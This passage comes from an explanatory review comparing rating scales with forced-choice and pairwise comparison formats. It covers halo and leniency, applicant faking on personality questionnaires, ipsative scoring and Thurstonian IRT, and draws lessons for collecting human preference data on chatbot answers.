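Brown and colleagues scored these answers in three ways. First, they used the ratings as they stood. Second, they added a "method factor" to the analysis of the ratings. This was a single quantity for each assessment that could raise or lower all 160 ratings, some more than others, so that the competency scores reflected only what was left. Third, they used only the choices of best and worst, with a model based on Thurstone's law that avoids ipsative scores, which cannot be used to compare people.

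| | Plain ratings | Corrected ratings | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between competencies | 0.51 to 0.65 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Agreement between two raters of one manager, average competency | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Agreement between two raters of one manager, overall score | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Correlation of others' assessments with matching personality traits | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

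Under plain ratings, even competencies as unrelated as specialist knowledge and resilience correlated at 0.4 to 0.5, and a single factor was enough to describe all 16 competencies. In effect, the questionnaire measured whether the rater thought well of the manager. With the correction, that correlation fell to zero, while commercial awareness and strategic orientation, which are plausibly related, still correlated at 0.6 to 0.7. Forced choice produced much the same pattern.

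Correcting the ratings by modelling the bias therefore did almost as well as preventing it with forced choice on most measures. For individual competencies, agreement between raters rose from 0.25 to 0.31 with the correction and to 0.33 with forced choice. For the overall score, however, the correction barely helped, while forced choice raised agreement from 0.21 to 0.31. Brown and colleagues also point out that the scoring model for forced choice can be set up once and reused, whereas the method factor can change with each new setting and has to be estimated again.

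The distortion they found was strongest for statements that describe an ideal manager, such as "is effective in leading others", and weakest for ones like "works long hours", so it was not simple leniency. In AI feedback terms, it is closer to an answer-dependent bias than to a uniform rater error. Forced choice therefore removes it only when the statements in a block are equally prone to it.

The correction may also have removed some true differences between managers. Agreement between two raters of the same manager was 0.24 on the method factor, about the same as on the competencies under plain ratings. Brown and colleagues conclude that raters overreported the virtues of particular managers, but raters would also agree if some managers really were better all round and the method factor had absorbed part of that difference.

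Raters in the study answered both formats side by side, so their answers in one may have influenced their answers in the other. They scored four statements together, knowing that a choice would follow, which may have led them to give more varied scores than they would in an ordinary rating questionnaire. They may also have made choices that matched the scores they had just written down. Either effect would make the two formats' results more similar, so the small gap between corrected ratings and forced choice might have been wider if different people had answered each format.

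Forced choice reduces halo here because the rater has to decide what one manager is best at. When choosing between two chatbot answers, however, a rater who likes answer A in general can pick it for accuracy, clarity and tone alike, so the comparisons still contain the halo. To get the effect that Brown and colleagues describe, a developer would have to ask whether a given answer is more accurate than it is clear. Halo may well be present in ratings of AI answers. In the summarisation data, the four dimensions had an average internal consistency of 0.85, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, though good summaries may simply tend to be good in every respect.

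### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers

If forcing a choice generally made judgments more reliable, raters of chatbot answers would agree more when comparing than when rating. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of answers from a public data set by the AI company Anthropic. Each student did both tasks on the same answers, at different times and in a new order. In one task, they rated single answers from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better of two answers or neither, and said whether the winner was a little or much better. Two students judged each item.

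Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons. These numbers aren't quite comparable, because it is easier to agree that one answer is awful and another excellent than to agree on how much two similar answers differ. Dsouza and Kovatchev therefore also turned each student's two ratings into a preference. Kappa was then 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for comparisons, so neither format had a clear advantage.

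The conversion uses two ratings from the same student, so the student's leniency had already cancelled out. The result therefore does not contradict the algebra of cancellation, but suggests that once leniency is gone, choosing is no more consistent than scoring for this kind of material. It also fits poorly with the idea that each person has a fixed opinion which both formats reveal. The same student's ratings and comparisons matched for only 60 percent of pairs, counting "neither" as a verdict. The pairs on which two students disagreed when rating were mostly different from those on which they disagreed when comparing.

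Agreement is also an imperfect test of quality, because raters who share a bias agree with one another. The experts who judged paintings in both formats did agree more when comparing, so which format produces more agreement seems to depend on what people are judging.

### When comparing beats scoring

Experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) help to explain the difference. The researchers gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for small payments. Each task went to 100 workers, some of whom gave numbers while the rest chose the larger of two items. The researchers then turned each worker's numbers into choices and counted the errors on tasks with known answers. For taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, they counted how often workers contradicted one another.

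| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
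| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was more accurate every time, and again leniency can't be the reason, since both scores in each pair came from the same worker. People don't seem to compare two things by first scoring each one. The gain was largest for distances between cities, at 29 percentage points, and only 2 to 5 points for taglines and search results, the tasks most like judging a chatbot's answer. This small gain is consistent with the negligible difference that Dsouza and Kovatchev found. Comparing saves time more reliably than it improves accuracy, and a developer could use that time to collect more judgments.

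A single comparison still contains less information than a score, so a lower error rate does not settle which format gives the better final estimate. Shah and colleagues analysed the problem mathematically. Suppose people give n scores, spread evenly over d items, and the random error in a score has variance σ_c². The best possible estimate then has an average squared error per item of

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

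With 10 items, 1,000 scores and a variance of 1, the error is 0.01. The error for comparisons has the same form, but the variance of the noise in a comparison replaces σ_c², and the result is multiplied by a factor that depends on how widely the items differ in quality relative to the noise. Doubling the number of judgments therefore halves the error in both formats, so the format that is better for a small project is also better for a large one. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) confirms that which format is better depends only on the two noise levels and the range of quality.

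The theory gives little help in choosing a format for a particular case, because the multiplier is known only within wide limits. Taken literally, the bounds of Shah and colleagues guarantee an advantage for comparisons only when the noise variance of comparisons is at least 80 times smaller than that of scores. They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. When they estimated the true values from five workers per format, the squared error for distances was about half as large with comparisons (0.168) as with scores (0.330). For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had been about equally noisy, scores were very slightly better, at 0.350 against 0.358.

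That analysis treats a score as the true quality plus random noise. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) also let the rater distort the scale. In their main example, an answer whose true quality is r, between 0 and 1, gets an average rating of r². The answers keep their order, but two mediocre ones with qualities of 0.1 and 0.2 get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04. The gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03, so detecting it takes about eleven times as many ratings if the noise stays the same size. They prove that learning from comparisons has a better guarantee than learning from ratings when this kind of distortion is extreme.

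Ji and colleagues also prove that comparisons lose their advantage if raters are as biased and uncertain when they compare as when they rate. The usual mathematical model of a comparison assumes a mild kind of human error, and they attribute much of the format's theoretical success to that assumption. Experiments would have to show whether real raters are less biased when they compare.

Ratings do worst when each rater's scale is distorted in some arbitrary way. Wang and Shah prove that if different people rate each of two items, no number of raters guarantees that the average, the median or a count of wins will beat a coin toss at identifying the better item. One rater who adds an enormous bonus decides the average for the item they rate. A five-point scale limits the damage because nobody can add more than four points.

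Their remedy, trusting large gaps more than small ones, loses accuracy when raters are well calibrated. In a simulation with two accurate raters, taking the higher score would always be right, while one version of their rule is right only about 62 percent of the time. If one rater adds a full point to every score, taking the higher score is no better than guessing, and the rule is right about 55 percent of the time. A developer who knows something about the raters, for example from shared answers and a Rasch model, can do much better than a rule that assumes nothing about them.

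### What comparisons leave in place

Raters may favour whichever answer comes first, and adjusting for severity does not correct this. Ratings collected separately can be used to check for it. In the comparisons that Dsouza and Kovatchev collected, students chose the first answer 43 percent of the time and the second 37 percent. The first answers were probably better, because when the students rated the same answers singly, 23 percent of those that had come first got the top score, against 16 percent of the others. Comparisons alone could not have shown this unless the answers' positions had been swapped.

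Raters also differ in how readily they declare a tie. Suppose each rater calls a tie when two answers seem closer than some threshold. If answer A seems half a point better than B to two raters, the one with a threshold of 0.3 picks A and the one with a threshold of 1 calls a tie. Comparison cancels leniency but not this habit, which resembles centrality in ratings. If the developer discards ties, the second rater contributes only easy cases, and more decisive raters supply most of the close calls.

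Much of the disagreement among the students involved ties. Two of them gave the same verdict on 59 percent of pairs and chose opposite answers on 19 percent. On the remaining 22 percent, one had a preference and the other had none. Uneven use of ties could explain at most that 22 percent, because some of it will be chance and some a real difference of opinion. Forbidding ties removes this unevenness from the data but makes undecided raters guess. Asking whether the winner is "slightly" or "much" better brings back a small rating scale, which raters can also use unevenly, since some never choose "much".

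A change in what a rater values is harder to deal with. Say answer A is one point more complete than B, and B is one point more concise. A rater who gives completeness a weight of 0.6 and conciseness 0.4 prefers A by 0.2. If a month of reading long answers tires the rater and reverses the weights, the rater prefers B by 0.2. Both choices are sincere, and the rater's severity need not have changed. The subtraction that removes leniency doesn't remove this change, because the two answers differ on the qualities whose weights moved.

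A model with one severity per rater per day would also miss this. Uto describes a version by Hoskens and Wilson in which each rater has a separate severity for each item at each point in time. Applied to ratings of separate qualities, it could show that a rater had become harder to please on conciseness but not on accuracy. Comparisons that record only the winner lack this detail, but a developer who collects only comparisons can still look for the change by showing raters some of their old pairs again and checking whether the reversed choices tend to favour one kind of answer.

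## Deliberate faking in questionnaires

Job applicants often misreport their personalities on questionnaires because a better score may get them hired, whereas lenient or tired raters still report what they think. Psychologists use the term "faking" for deliberately distorting one's answers to gain a benefit. They have studied forced choice as a defence against faking since the 1940s, and their experiments directly test whether making people choose stops them from misreporting.

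Many applicants fake, but probably not most. *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format* (Frick, 2021) gives a consensus figure of about 25 percent, with estimates running from 14 to 40 percent. *How do applicants fake?* (Fuechtenhans and Brown, 2022) cites a higher range of 30 to 50 percent. It also cites a survey in the United States, Iceland and Switzerland in which 32 percent of people admitted overstating their good qualities on a questionnaire at some point.

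### How psychologists measure faking

The simplest way to study faking is to tell people to fake. In a within-subjects study, the same people take a test twice, once honestly and once as if they were the ideal candidate for a job. In a between-subjects study, one group answers honestly and another group fakes. Another method compares the scores of real applicants with those of incumbents, who already have the job and gain nothing from a high score.

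Researchers usually express the result as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

$$d=\frac{M_{\mathrm{faked}}-M_{\mathrm{honest}}}{SD}$$

If d is 0.5, the average faker scores higher than 69 percent of honest respondents. If d is 1, the figure is 84 percent.

For single-stimulus tests, the usual baseline comes from a 1999 meta-analysis by Viswesvaran and Ones, which found an average score inflation of d = 0.50 between subjects and 0.70 within subjects. *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests* (Huber, Kuncel and colleagues, 2021) lists the meta-analysis's within-subjects results for the Big Five, the broad traits that most personality tests measure: 0.47 for agreeableness, 0.54 for extraversion, 0.76 for openness, 0.89 for conscientiousness and 0.93 for emotional stability.

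Real applicants inflate their scores less than people told to fake. In a 2006 meta-analysis cited by Huber and colleagues, applicants scored about 0.5 higher than non-applicants on conscientiousness and emotional stability, and less than 0.2 higher on the other three traits. That comparison is harder to interpret because applicants and employees differ in other ways. Employers have already selected the employees, some of those hired have since left, and those who remain may not take the test seriously. Studies that instruct people to fake avoid these problems, but they measure how much people can fake when told to, which may be more than they would on their own.

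An average also doesn't show how unevenly people fake. If every applicant added half a standard deviation to their score, the employer would still hire the same people. If a quarter of them added a full standard deviation and the rest were honest, d would be only 0.25, but a faker with an average true score would score as well as an honest applicant who is better than 84 percent of the others.

### The forced-choice meta-analyses

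*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) gives the most favourable estimate for forced choice. It compared scores from high-stakes situations, real or simulated, with scores from low-stakes ones and found an overall inflation of just 0.06. Inflation was 0.03 for tests whose blocks mix statements about different traits and 0.13 for tests whose blocks stick to one trait. Tests were more resistant to faking when the statements in a block were equally desirable, and scores were more inflated for traits that mattered for the job.

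Researchers who published another meta-analysis in 2021 objected that one study of an army personality test, with over 120,000 people, largely determined these results. That study's "honest" group took the test alongside measures used in a real selection process, and nobody told them it was only for research. They may well have been faking too, in which case we can learn little about the format from a small difference between the groups. The critics also found that Cao and Drasgow had counted people twice in studies where the same people answered honestly and then faked. Cao and Drasgow themselves report that the advantage of mixing traits is inconsistent when large samples are excluded.

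The 2021 meta-analysis covered 82 samples and 106,266 people. It compared its results for applicants with the average of two earlier meta-analyses of single-stimulus tests. The forced-choice column below is for quasi-ipsative tests, whose scores do not have to add up to the same total for everyone.

| Trait | Single stimulus, applicants | Forced choice, applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.34 | 0.05 |
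| Openness | 0.31 | −0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.35 |

With forced choice, the inflation disappears or turns negative on four traits, but on conscientiousness, which nearly every employer wants, it is practically the same in both formats. The five forced-choice figures average 0.03, which overstates resistance to faking because it combines a gain on conscientiousness with losses on traits where applicants could accept lower scores. Cao and Drasgow's 0.06 averages over traits in the same way. In a fully ipsative test, where the scores must add up to a constant, the average change would be zero however much people faked.

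The 2021 meta-analysis concluded that quasi-ipsative tests resist faking better than fully ipsative ones, especially on conscientiousness. Its figures for conscientiousness, corrected for measurement error, support this in only one of three designs.

| Design | Fully ipsative | Quasi-ipsative |
|---|---|---|
| Within subjects | 1.27 (366 people) | 0.49 (3,332 people) |
| Between subjects | 0.20 (588 people) | 0.64 (5,214 people) |
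| Applicants | 0.15 (912 people) | 0.43 (93,840 people) |

The 1.27 comes from six small samples, and the order reverses in the other two rows. The totals also share the weakness that the authors criticised in the earlier work. Nine applicant samples supply 91 percent of the people in the overall quasi-ipsative figure for conscientiousness, and five supply 92 percent of those in the figure for agreeableness.

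Both meta-analyses compared forced-choice tests with single-stimulus tests that other people had taken, often for other jobs. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by including only studies that used matched versions of a test in both formats. Faking raised scores by 0.75 in the single-stimulus versions and 0.41 in the forced-choice versions. On traits that were desirable in the context, it raised them by 0.99 and 0.61. By this estimate, the best available of the format's own effect, forced choice removes a bit less than half of the inflation overall and somewhat less on desirable traits.

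### An experiment with strong and weak motives

Huber and colleagues tested whether the results of instructed faking hold when people have a more ordinary reason to fake. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 652 who passed attention checks. Some took a single-stimulus test of 15 traits, and others took one of two versions of a forced-choice test made of 100 pairs of statements. The statements in a pair could differ in desirability, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.10 in the strict version and 0.20 in the relaxed one.

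About half of the participants took their test twice, once honestly and once as if they were an ideal job applicant. The rest took it once, with a mild incentive. They could qualify for a second part of the study, and a chance at one of ten $10 bonuses, if they had traits that employers want. The instructions warned that false answers could disqualify them.

When told to fake, people raised their scores by an average of 0.81 on the single-stimulus test, 0.28 on the relaxed forced-choice test and 0.27 on the strict one. The increases varied a good deal from trait to trait.

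| Trait | Single stimulus | Forced choice, relaxed | Forced choice, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Drive | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Cooperativeness | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Assertiveness | 0.74 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Social awareness | 0.64 | −0.04 | −0.22 |
| Sensitivity | 0.52 | −0.19 | −0.21 |

On the single-stimulus test, people claimed all the good qualities. With forced choice, they could claim ambition only by passing over another quality, so they gave up sensitivity and kept the traits that sound useful at work. Matching the statements more strictly on attractiveness did not reduce average faking, and may have pushed people further towards this strategy. Huber and colleagues suggest that when two statements are equally attractive in general, people choose by asking which one the job needs. The stricter and looser versions were not very different, so the experiment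 is a weak test of strictness.

The mild incentive raised scores by only 0.13 on the single-stimulus test and by 0.08 and 0.04 on the forced-choice tests, and the differences between formats were not statistically significant. If few people have a strong reason to fake, there is little faking for forced choice to prevent.

*Examining the fakability of forced-choice individual differences measures* (Cao, 2016), a study of 1,559 people, found a more pronounced version of the same pattern in questionnaires about vocational interests. People who were told to fake their answers exaggerated their interest in the field that matched the job. Forced choice reduced exaggeration for the other fields but not for the matching one.

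### Whether faked scores still predict anything

An employer may not mind inflated scores as long as they still predict who will do well. Psychologists call the correlation between a score and an outcome such as job performance the score's criterion validity. *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (Dunlop, Xia and Anglim, 2025) reviews the evidence and concludes that faking lowers validity but leaves the scores with some useful predictive power.

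It is less clear whether forced choice protects validity. In the matched tests that Speer and colleagues analysed, the two formats predicted outcomes about equally well overall, but forced choice predicted them better when people were faking. In Cao's study, faking reduced validity as much with forced choice as without it. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, the average validity of honest scores was 0.15 in every format. When people faked, it stayed at 0.15 for the single-stimulus test and was 0.09 and 0.14 for the forced-choice tests, differences that could be due to chance.

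Faked single-stimulus scores still predicted outcomes, even though a person's honest and faked scores on the same trait correlated at only 0.32 on average. Huber and colleagues found that one general factor accounted for 61 percent of the variation in the faked single-stimulus scores, up from 36 percent in the honest ones. When they removed this factor, the validity of the faked scores dropped from 0.15 to 0.01. The faked scores seem to have measured how well people understood what an ideal employee looks like, and that understanding was related to the outcomes. With forced choice, validity after the same correction was 0.05 and 0.07, so the scores retained a little more information about individual traits.

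The outcomes may make the single-stimulus test look better than it is, since people reported their own job performance on similar rating scales. The result still matters to anyone who checks a measurement only by what it predicts. HumRRO, the research organisation where Huber works, gives the example of a company that wants conscientious employees but gets people who know how to appear conscientious.

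### How matching stops people from faking

When the statements in a block are matched for desirability, the bias affects them all equally, so a respondent who wants to fake has no better basis for answering than the truth.

Fuechtenhans and Brown interviewed 32 people who had just answered forced-choice blocks as if they were applying for their dream job. They describe the process in four steps: people recall what they know about themselves, rank the statements, decide whether to edit that ranking, and submit it. Interviewees found blocks that mixed desirable and undesirable statements easier to answer than blocks whose statements were matched in desirability. Some blocks contained ambiguous statements, such as "I tell people exactly what I think", which might impress one employer and put off another.

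Frick turned the decision to edit into a statistical model. It treats each answer as either honest or faked, and gives the probability that person j fakes block k as

$$P(\mathrm{fake}_{jk})=\Phi(\theta_j+\alpha_k),\qquad \Phi(\alpha_k)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(p_{kr}-\frac{1}{R}\right)^2$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability, and θ is the person's tendency to fake. R is the number of ways to order the statements, and p is the share of fakers who choose a particular order. The block's fakability, α, depends on the sum, which is zero if fakers choose every order equally often and grows as they agree on which order is best.

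A block of three statements has six possible orders. If every faker picks the same order, the sum is 0.83, and a person with θ = 0 fakes the block 83 percent of the time. If half of the fakers pick one order and the rest split evenly over the other five, the sum is 0.13, and the same person fakes the block 13 percent of the time. A more determined person, with θ = 1, would still fake this second block 46 percent of the time. In this model, good matching discourages most people from faking but is less effective against strongly motivated people.

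Because the model infers fakability from people's choices, it can show where matching has failed. Frick found that matched blocks were less fakable on the whole than mixed ones, though some carefully matched blocks remained easy to fake. Test designers usually have people rate the desirability of each statement separately, but two statements with the same rating may not look equally good side by side. Desirability also depends on the job. In an experiment that Frick cites, people claimed to be more agreeable when they imagined applying to be a nurse than a manager. He, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *迫选测验中虚假作答行为建模及其在人格测评中的应用*, a paper on modelling such faking, argue that for these two reasons no forced-choice test can rule it out. They instead build the decision to edit one's answers into the scoring, which reduced or removed the effect of faking in a Big Five test.

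### When forced choice made faking worse

The dark triad consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people). Employers would like to measure these traits because they are associated with misconduct at work, but on a single-stimulus test anyone can deny being callous. Young (2018), in *Faking Resistance of a Forced-Choice Measure of the Dark Triad*, asked experts to judge how desirable each statement was and paired statements they judged about equally desirable. Then 705 people took the test in both single-stimulus and forced-choice formats, first answering honestly and then as an ideal job applicant would.

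People faked more with forced choice. They lowered their psychopathy scores further than on the single-stimulus test, and did the same for Machiavellianism under one of two scoring methods. They also raised their narcissism scores more than on the single-stimulus test. Young had expected them to hide narcissism, but they may have thought employers like it. Young cites research that found narcissistic people do well in interviews.

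If so, the statements in each pair were equally desirable in general but not for an applicant. Someone choosing between a narcissistic statement and a psychopathic one could look confident and deny the psychopathic one by picking the narcissistic one. On many pairs, most people chose the narcissistic statement, though far from everyone did. In *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?* (2024), Valone and Meade stress that the format failed even though its design followed best practice.

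### Matching against precision

Closely matched blocks are the hardest to fake, but they are also the least informative. For example, suppose Ana is well above average in conscientiousness (2) and somewhat above average in emotional stability (1), while Ben is below average in both (−1 and −2). If they have to choose between "I finish what I start" and "I stay calm under pressure", both lean equally strongly towards the first statement, because each person's conscientiousness is 1 point higher than their emotional stability. A test made only of such pairs can't distinguish Ana from Ben.

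Replacing the second statement with "I lose my temper easily" solves this problem. Less emotionally stable people agree with that statement more, so the choice now depends on the sum of the two traits, which is 3 for Ana and −3 for Ben. *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* (Bürkner, 2022) and other papers have shown mathematically that tests need some of these mixed pairs to estimate people's absolute levels reliably, unless they measure a great many traits. But a mixed pair has an obvious right answer, which Ben can see as well as Ana can.

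To see how much of each a test can have, researchers built four forced-choice versions of one personality test from the same 60 statements, each with 20 blocks of three. First, 2,147 people answered honestly, each taking one forced-choice version and the single-stimulus test. Three months later, 1,177 of them answered again as if applying for their dream job. The desirability gap in the table is the average difference between the most and least desirable statement in a block, on a five-point scale. The last column is the correlation between honest forced-choice and single-stimulus scores, corrected for unreliability.

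| Version | Blocks mixing positive and negative statements | Desirability gap | Inflation when faking | Agreement with single stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Single stimulus | – | – | 0.47 | – |

Version 1, the strictest, was the hardest to fake, but it agreed least with the single-stimulus test and was the worst at predicting outcomes such as job satisfaction, burnout and income. Versions 2 and 3 agreed with the single-stimulus test much better and were still harder to fake than that test, but they kept less than half of version 1's advantage. A designer can therefore gain accuracy by giving up much, but not all, of the protection. Version 4, in which many blocks paired an attractive statement with an unattractive one, was easier to fake than the single-stimulus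 test. The contrast probably made the favorable answer more obvious than it would have been with either statement alone.

Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *It's All Relative*, found the same trade-off across 49 samples of people with scores in both formats. Blocks of equally desirable statements tended to produce more ipsative scores, which resisted faking better but measured the intended traits less well. Modern scoring methods reduced the problem but removed it only when some of the blocks were unbalanced.

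Blocks with more statements may ease the trade-off a little. Li (2024) used Frick's model in *Forced-choice personality measurement to reduce faking in personnel selection* and found signs that such blocks are harder to fake, particularly when people mark only the statements most and least like them and when the statements are not very flattering.

### Language models that fake

Researchers also give personality questionnaires to language models, to check how consistently a model plays a character or whether it is biased. Models tend to give idealised answers, as applicants do. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested whether matched forced choice reduces this tendency in models too.

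Nine language models answered as each of 50 fictional characters with known Big Five profiles, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The models either rated 60 statements from 1 to 7 or compared the same statements in 30 pairs, also on a seven-point scale. The two statements in each pair were almost equally desirable, with an average gap of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.18 on a nine-point desirability scale.

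The instruction to impress changed single-stimulus scores a great deal in every model and forced-choice scores much less. Okada and colleagues knew the characters' true profiles, so they could also check accuracy directly, which is not possible in studies of people. Forced choice largely preserved the differences between characters, though the balance between accuracy and resistance to faking varied by model.

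These effect sizes are not comparable with the human results, because Okada and colleagues divide the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts, whereas Cohen's d uses the standard deviation of the scores. If characters' scores rise by an average of half a standard deviation, and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the same scale, Cohen's d is 0.5 but their measure is 5. The matching may also have suited these language-model respondents better than it would suit human applicants, because two language models supplied the desirability scores, which the researchers then checked against human norms.

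### What carries over to raters of AI answers

The comparisons developers collect for RLHF lack both features that make forced choice hard to fake. The two answers are not matched for desirability, and the rater judges them on a single dimension, usually overall quality. An applicant who claims to be hard-working in a mixed-trait block has to give up claiming to be kind, but a rater who wants answer B to win can pick B without giving up anything.

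The closest equivalent in personality testing is a block whose statements all concern one trait, such as "I finish what I start" and "I leave things until the last minute". Cao and Drasgow found more inflation in one-trait tests (0.13) than in tests that mix traits (0.03). But the disputed army test mixed traits, and its huge sample may explain why the second figure is so low. Version 4 of the 60-statement test is better evidence about unmatched options, and people faked it more than they faked ratings. Neither result predicts how much a dishonest rater could distort a comparison of two chatbot answers. But they remove the main reason to expect comparisons to resist deliberate misreporting better than ratings do, because forced choice earned its reputation for resisting faking with matched blocks.

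Developers would also struggle to match answers the way test designers match statements. Matching requires knowing what the faker wants, and designers got it wrong for narcissism even with job applicants, who all want the job. Raters' motives vary more, so a pair of answers that appeals equally to one rater may not appeal equally to another.

If raters had to say whether a single answer is more accurate than it is clear, they could not give a favourite full marks for everything. This format would also reduce halo. But their choices would show only what the answer is best at, and the reward model has to learn whether it is better than another answer. Adding statements about faults, such as "it contains a mistake", would restore information about overall quality, but it would also make the choice obvious to anyone who wants to promote the answer.

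Fakers shifted their inflation to the traits desirable for the job. A biased rater can likewise push one kind of answer up and another down while the average over all their judgments looks normal. In comparisons the average always looks normal, because every win for one answer is a loss for another and the average win rate is always 50 percent. A developer who suspects misreporting therefore has to look separately at each kind of answer that a rater might have a reason to favour.

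## What is lost when only comparisons are recorded

Every comparison has one winner and one loser, whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible. A large collection of comparisons can therefore contain almost no information about how good the answers are overall. Psychometricians encountered the same problem with forced-choice questionnaires long before AI developers did.

### Two people with the same scores

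Suppose Chloe's true levels of conscientiousness, sociability and calmness are 7, 6 and 5, and Dan's are 3, 2 and 1. Both rank "I finish what I start" first, "I put people at ease" second and "I stay calm under pressure" last. Traditional scoring gives a trait two points when its statement is ranked first, one when second and none when last. After 20 blocks like this, Chloe and Dan both score 40, 20 and 0, although Dan's strongest trait is weaker than Chloe's weakest. If they had rated each statement separately, Chloe would probably have given higher ratings than Dan throughout.

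The term for such scores, ipsative, comes from the Latin *ipse* ("himself"). Each block hands out three points, so everyone who completes the test gets 60 in total. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, describe what this fixed total does to the statistics. A sum that never varies has a variance of zero. If a test has k traits whose scores X all have variance σ², and the average covariance between two of them is c, then

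$$0=\mathrm{Var}(X_1+\dots+X_k)=k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{c}{\sigma^2}=-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

The ratio on the right is the average correlation between traits. With three traits it has to be −0.5, even if conscientious people also tend to be sociable and calm. With 30 traits it is only −0.03, which allows a realistic mix of positive and negative correlations.

The covariances between the trait scores and any outside measure the test is supposed to predict, such as sales, must also add up to zero. If higher conscientiousness scores go with higher sales, higher scores on at least one other trait must go with lower sales, even if that trait also helps people sell.

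In quasi-ipsative tests, trait scores don't have to add up to the same total for everyone. One way to achieve this is to add a statement that counts towards no trait, such as "I enjoy long walks", and award 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four ranks. If Chloe ranks the walks last, her three traits share six points. If Dan ranks them first, his traits share only three. The extra statement allows the other three to be compared with something outside the test's traits, but the comparison is imperfect because people also differ in how much they like walking.

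### Thurstonian item response theory

A more thorough remedy is to stop adding up points. Item response theory is a family of models that estimate a person's traits from the probability of each response. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, built such a model on Thurstone's law of comparative judgment. It gives the probability that a person prefers statement i, which measures trait a, to statement k, which measures trait b, as

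$$P(i\succ k)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_k+\lambda_i\eta_a-\lambda_k\eta_b}{\sqrt{\psi_i^2+\psi_k^2}}\right)$$

Here η is the person's level on a trait and μ is how well a statement describes people on average. The loading λ measures how strongly a statement reflects its trait, and is negative for a statement such as "I lose my temper easily". The variances ψ² cover everything else that affects the person's reaction to each statement.

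When both items in a pair have positive loadings, the choice depends on the difference between the traits, which is the same for Chloe and Dan. If one loading is negative, the choice depends on their sum instead, as it did for Ana and Ben. The model can recover each person's actual trait levels from a mix of both kinds of pair.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares tested this on simulated people whose true trait levels they knew. The table shows the correlation between true and estimated levels for tests with 12 statements per trait.

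| Test | All statements positive | Positive and negative mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated traits, pairs | about 0.6 | about 0.87 |
| Five traits, pairs | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Five traits, blocks of three | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Five traits, blocks of four | 0.87 | 0.94 |

With two traits and only positive statements, doubling the length of the test hardly helped. The correlation fell to about 0.35 when the traits were positively related, because the differences between them were then small. More traits help because few people are high or low on all of them, so a person's other traits provide a rough baseline. Recovery is therefore good when a test mixes positive and negative statements or measures many traits that are not strongly related.

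Real questionnaires do somewhat worse. When 438 volunteers answered the same 60 statements in both formats, the two sets of trait estimates correlated at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the trait. The forced-choice estimates were also less reliable, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a five-point rating contains more information than a yes-or-no outcome.

Blocks that mix positive and negative statements are also easy to fake, so Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019), in *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models*, argue that the statements in a block must be all positive or all negative. *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality* (2024) reports simulations in which the two formats converge on the same information when a test has many statements and includes both positive and negative ones. That information includes social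 desirability, which forced choice was meant to keep out.

### Whether the better model predicts job performance

If Thurstonian scores are closer to people's real traits, they should predict work performance better than ipsative scores, which come from simple point-counting. The first evidence, from 219 call-centre operators, suggested a modest gain. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares found that Thurstonian scores correlated with bonuses more strongly than ipsative scores did, by 0.09 on average. A 2018 study of 417 university students found no improvement in predicting outcomes outside work.

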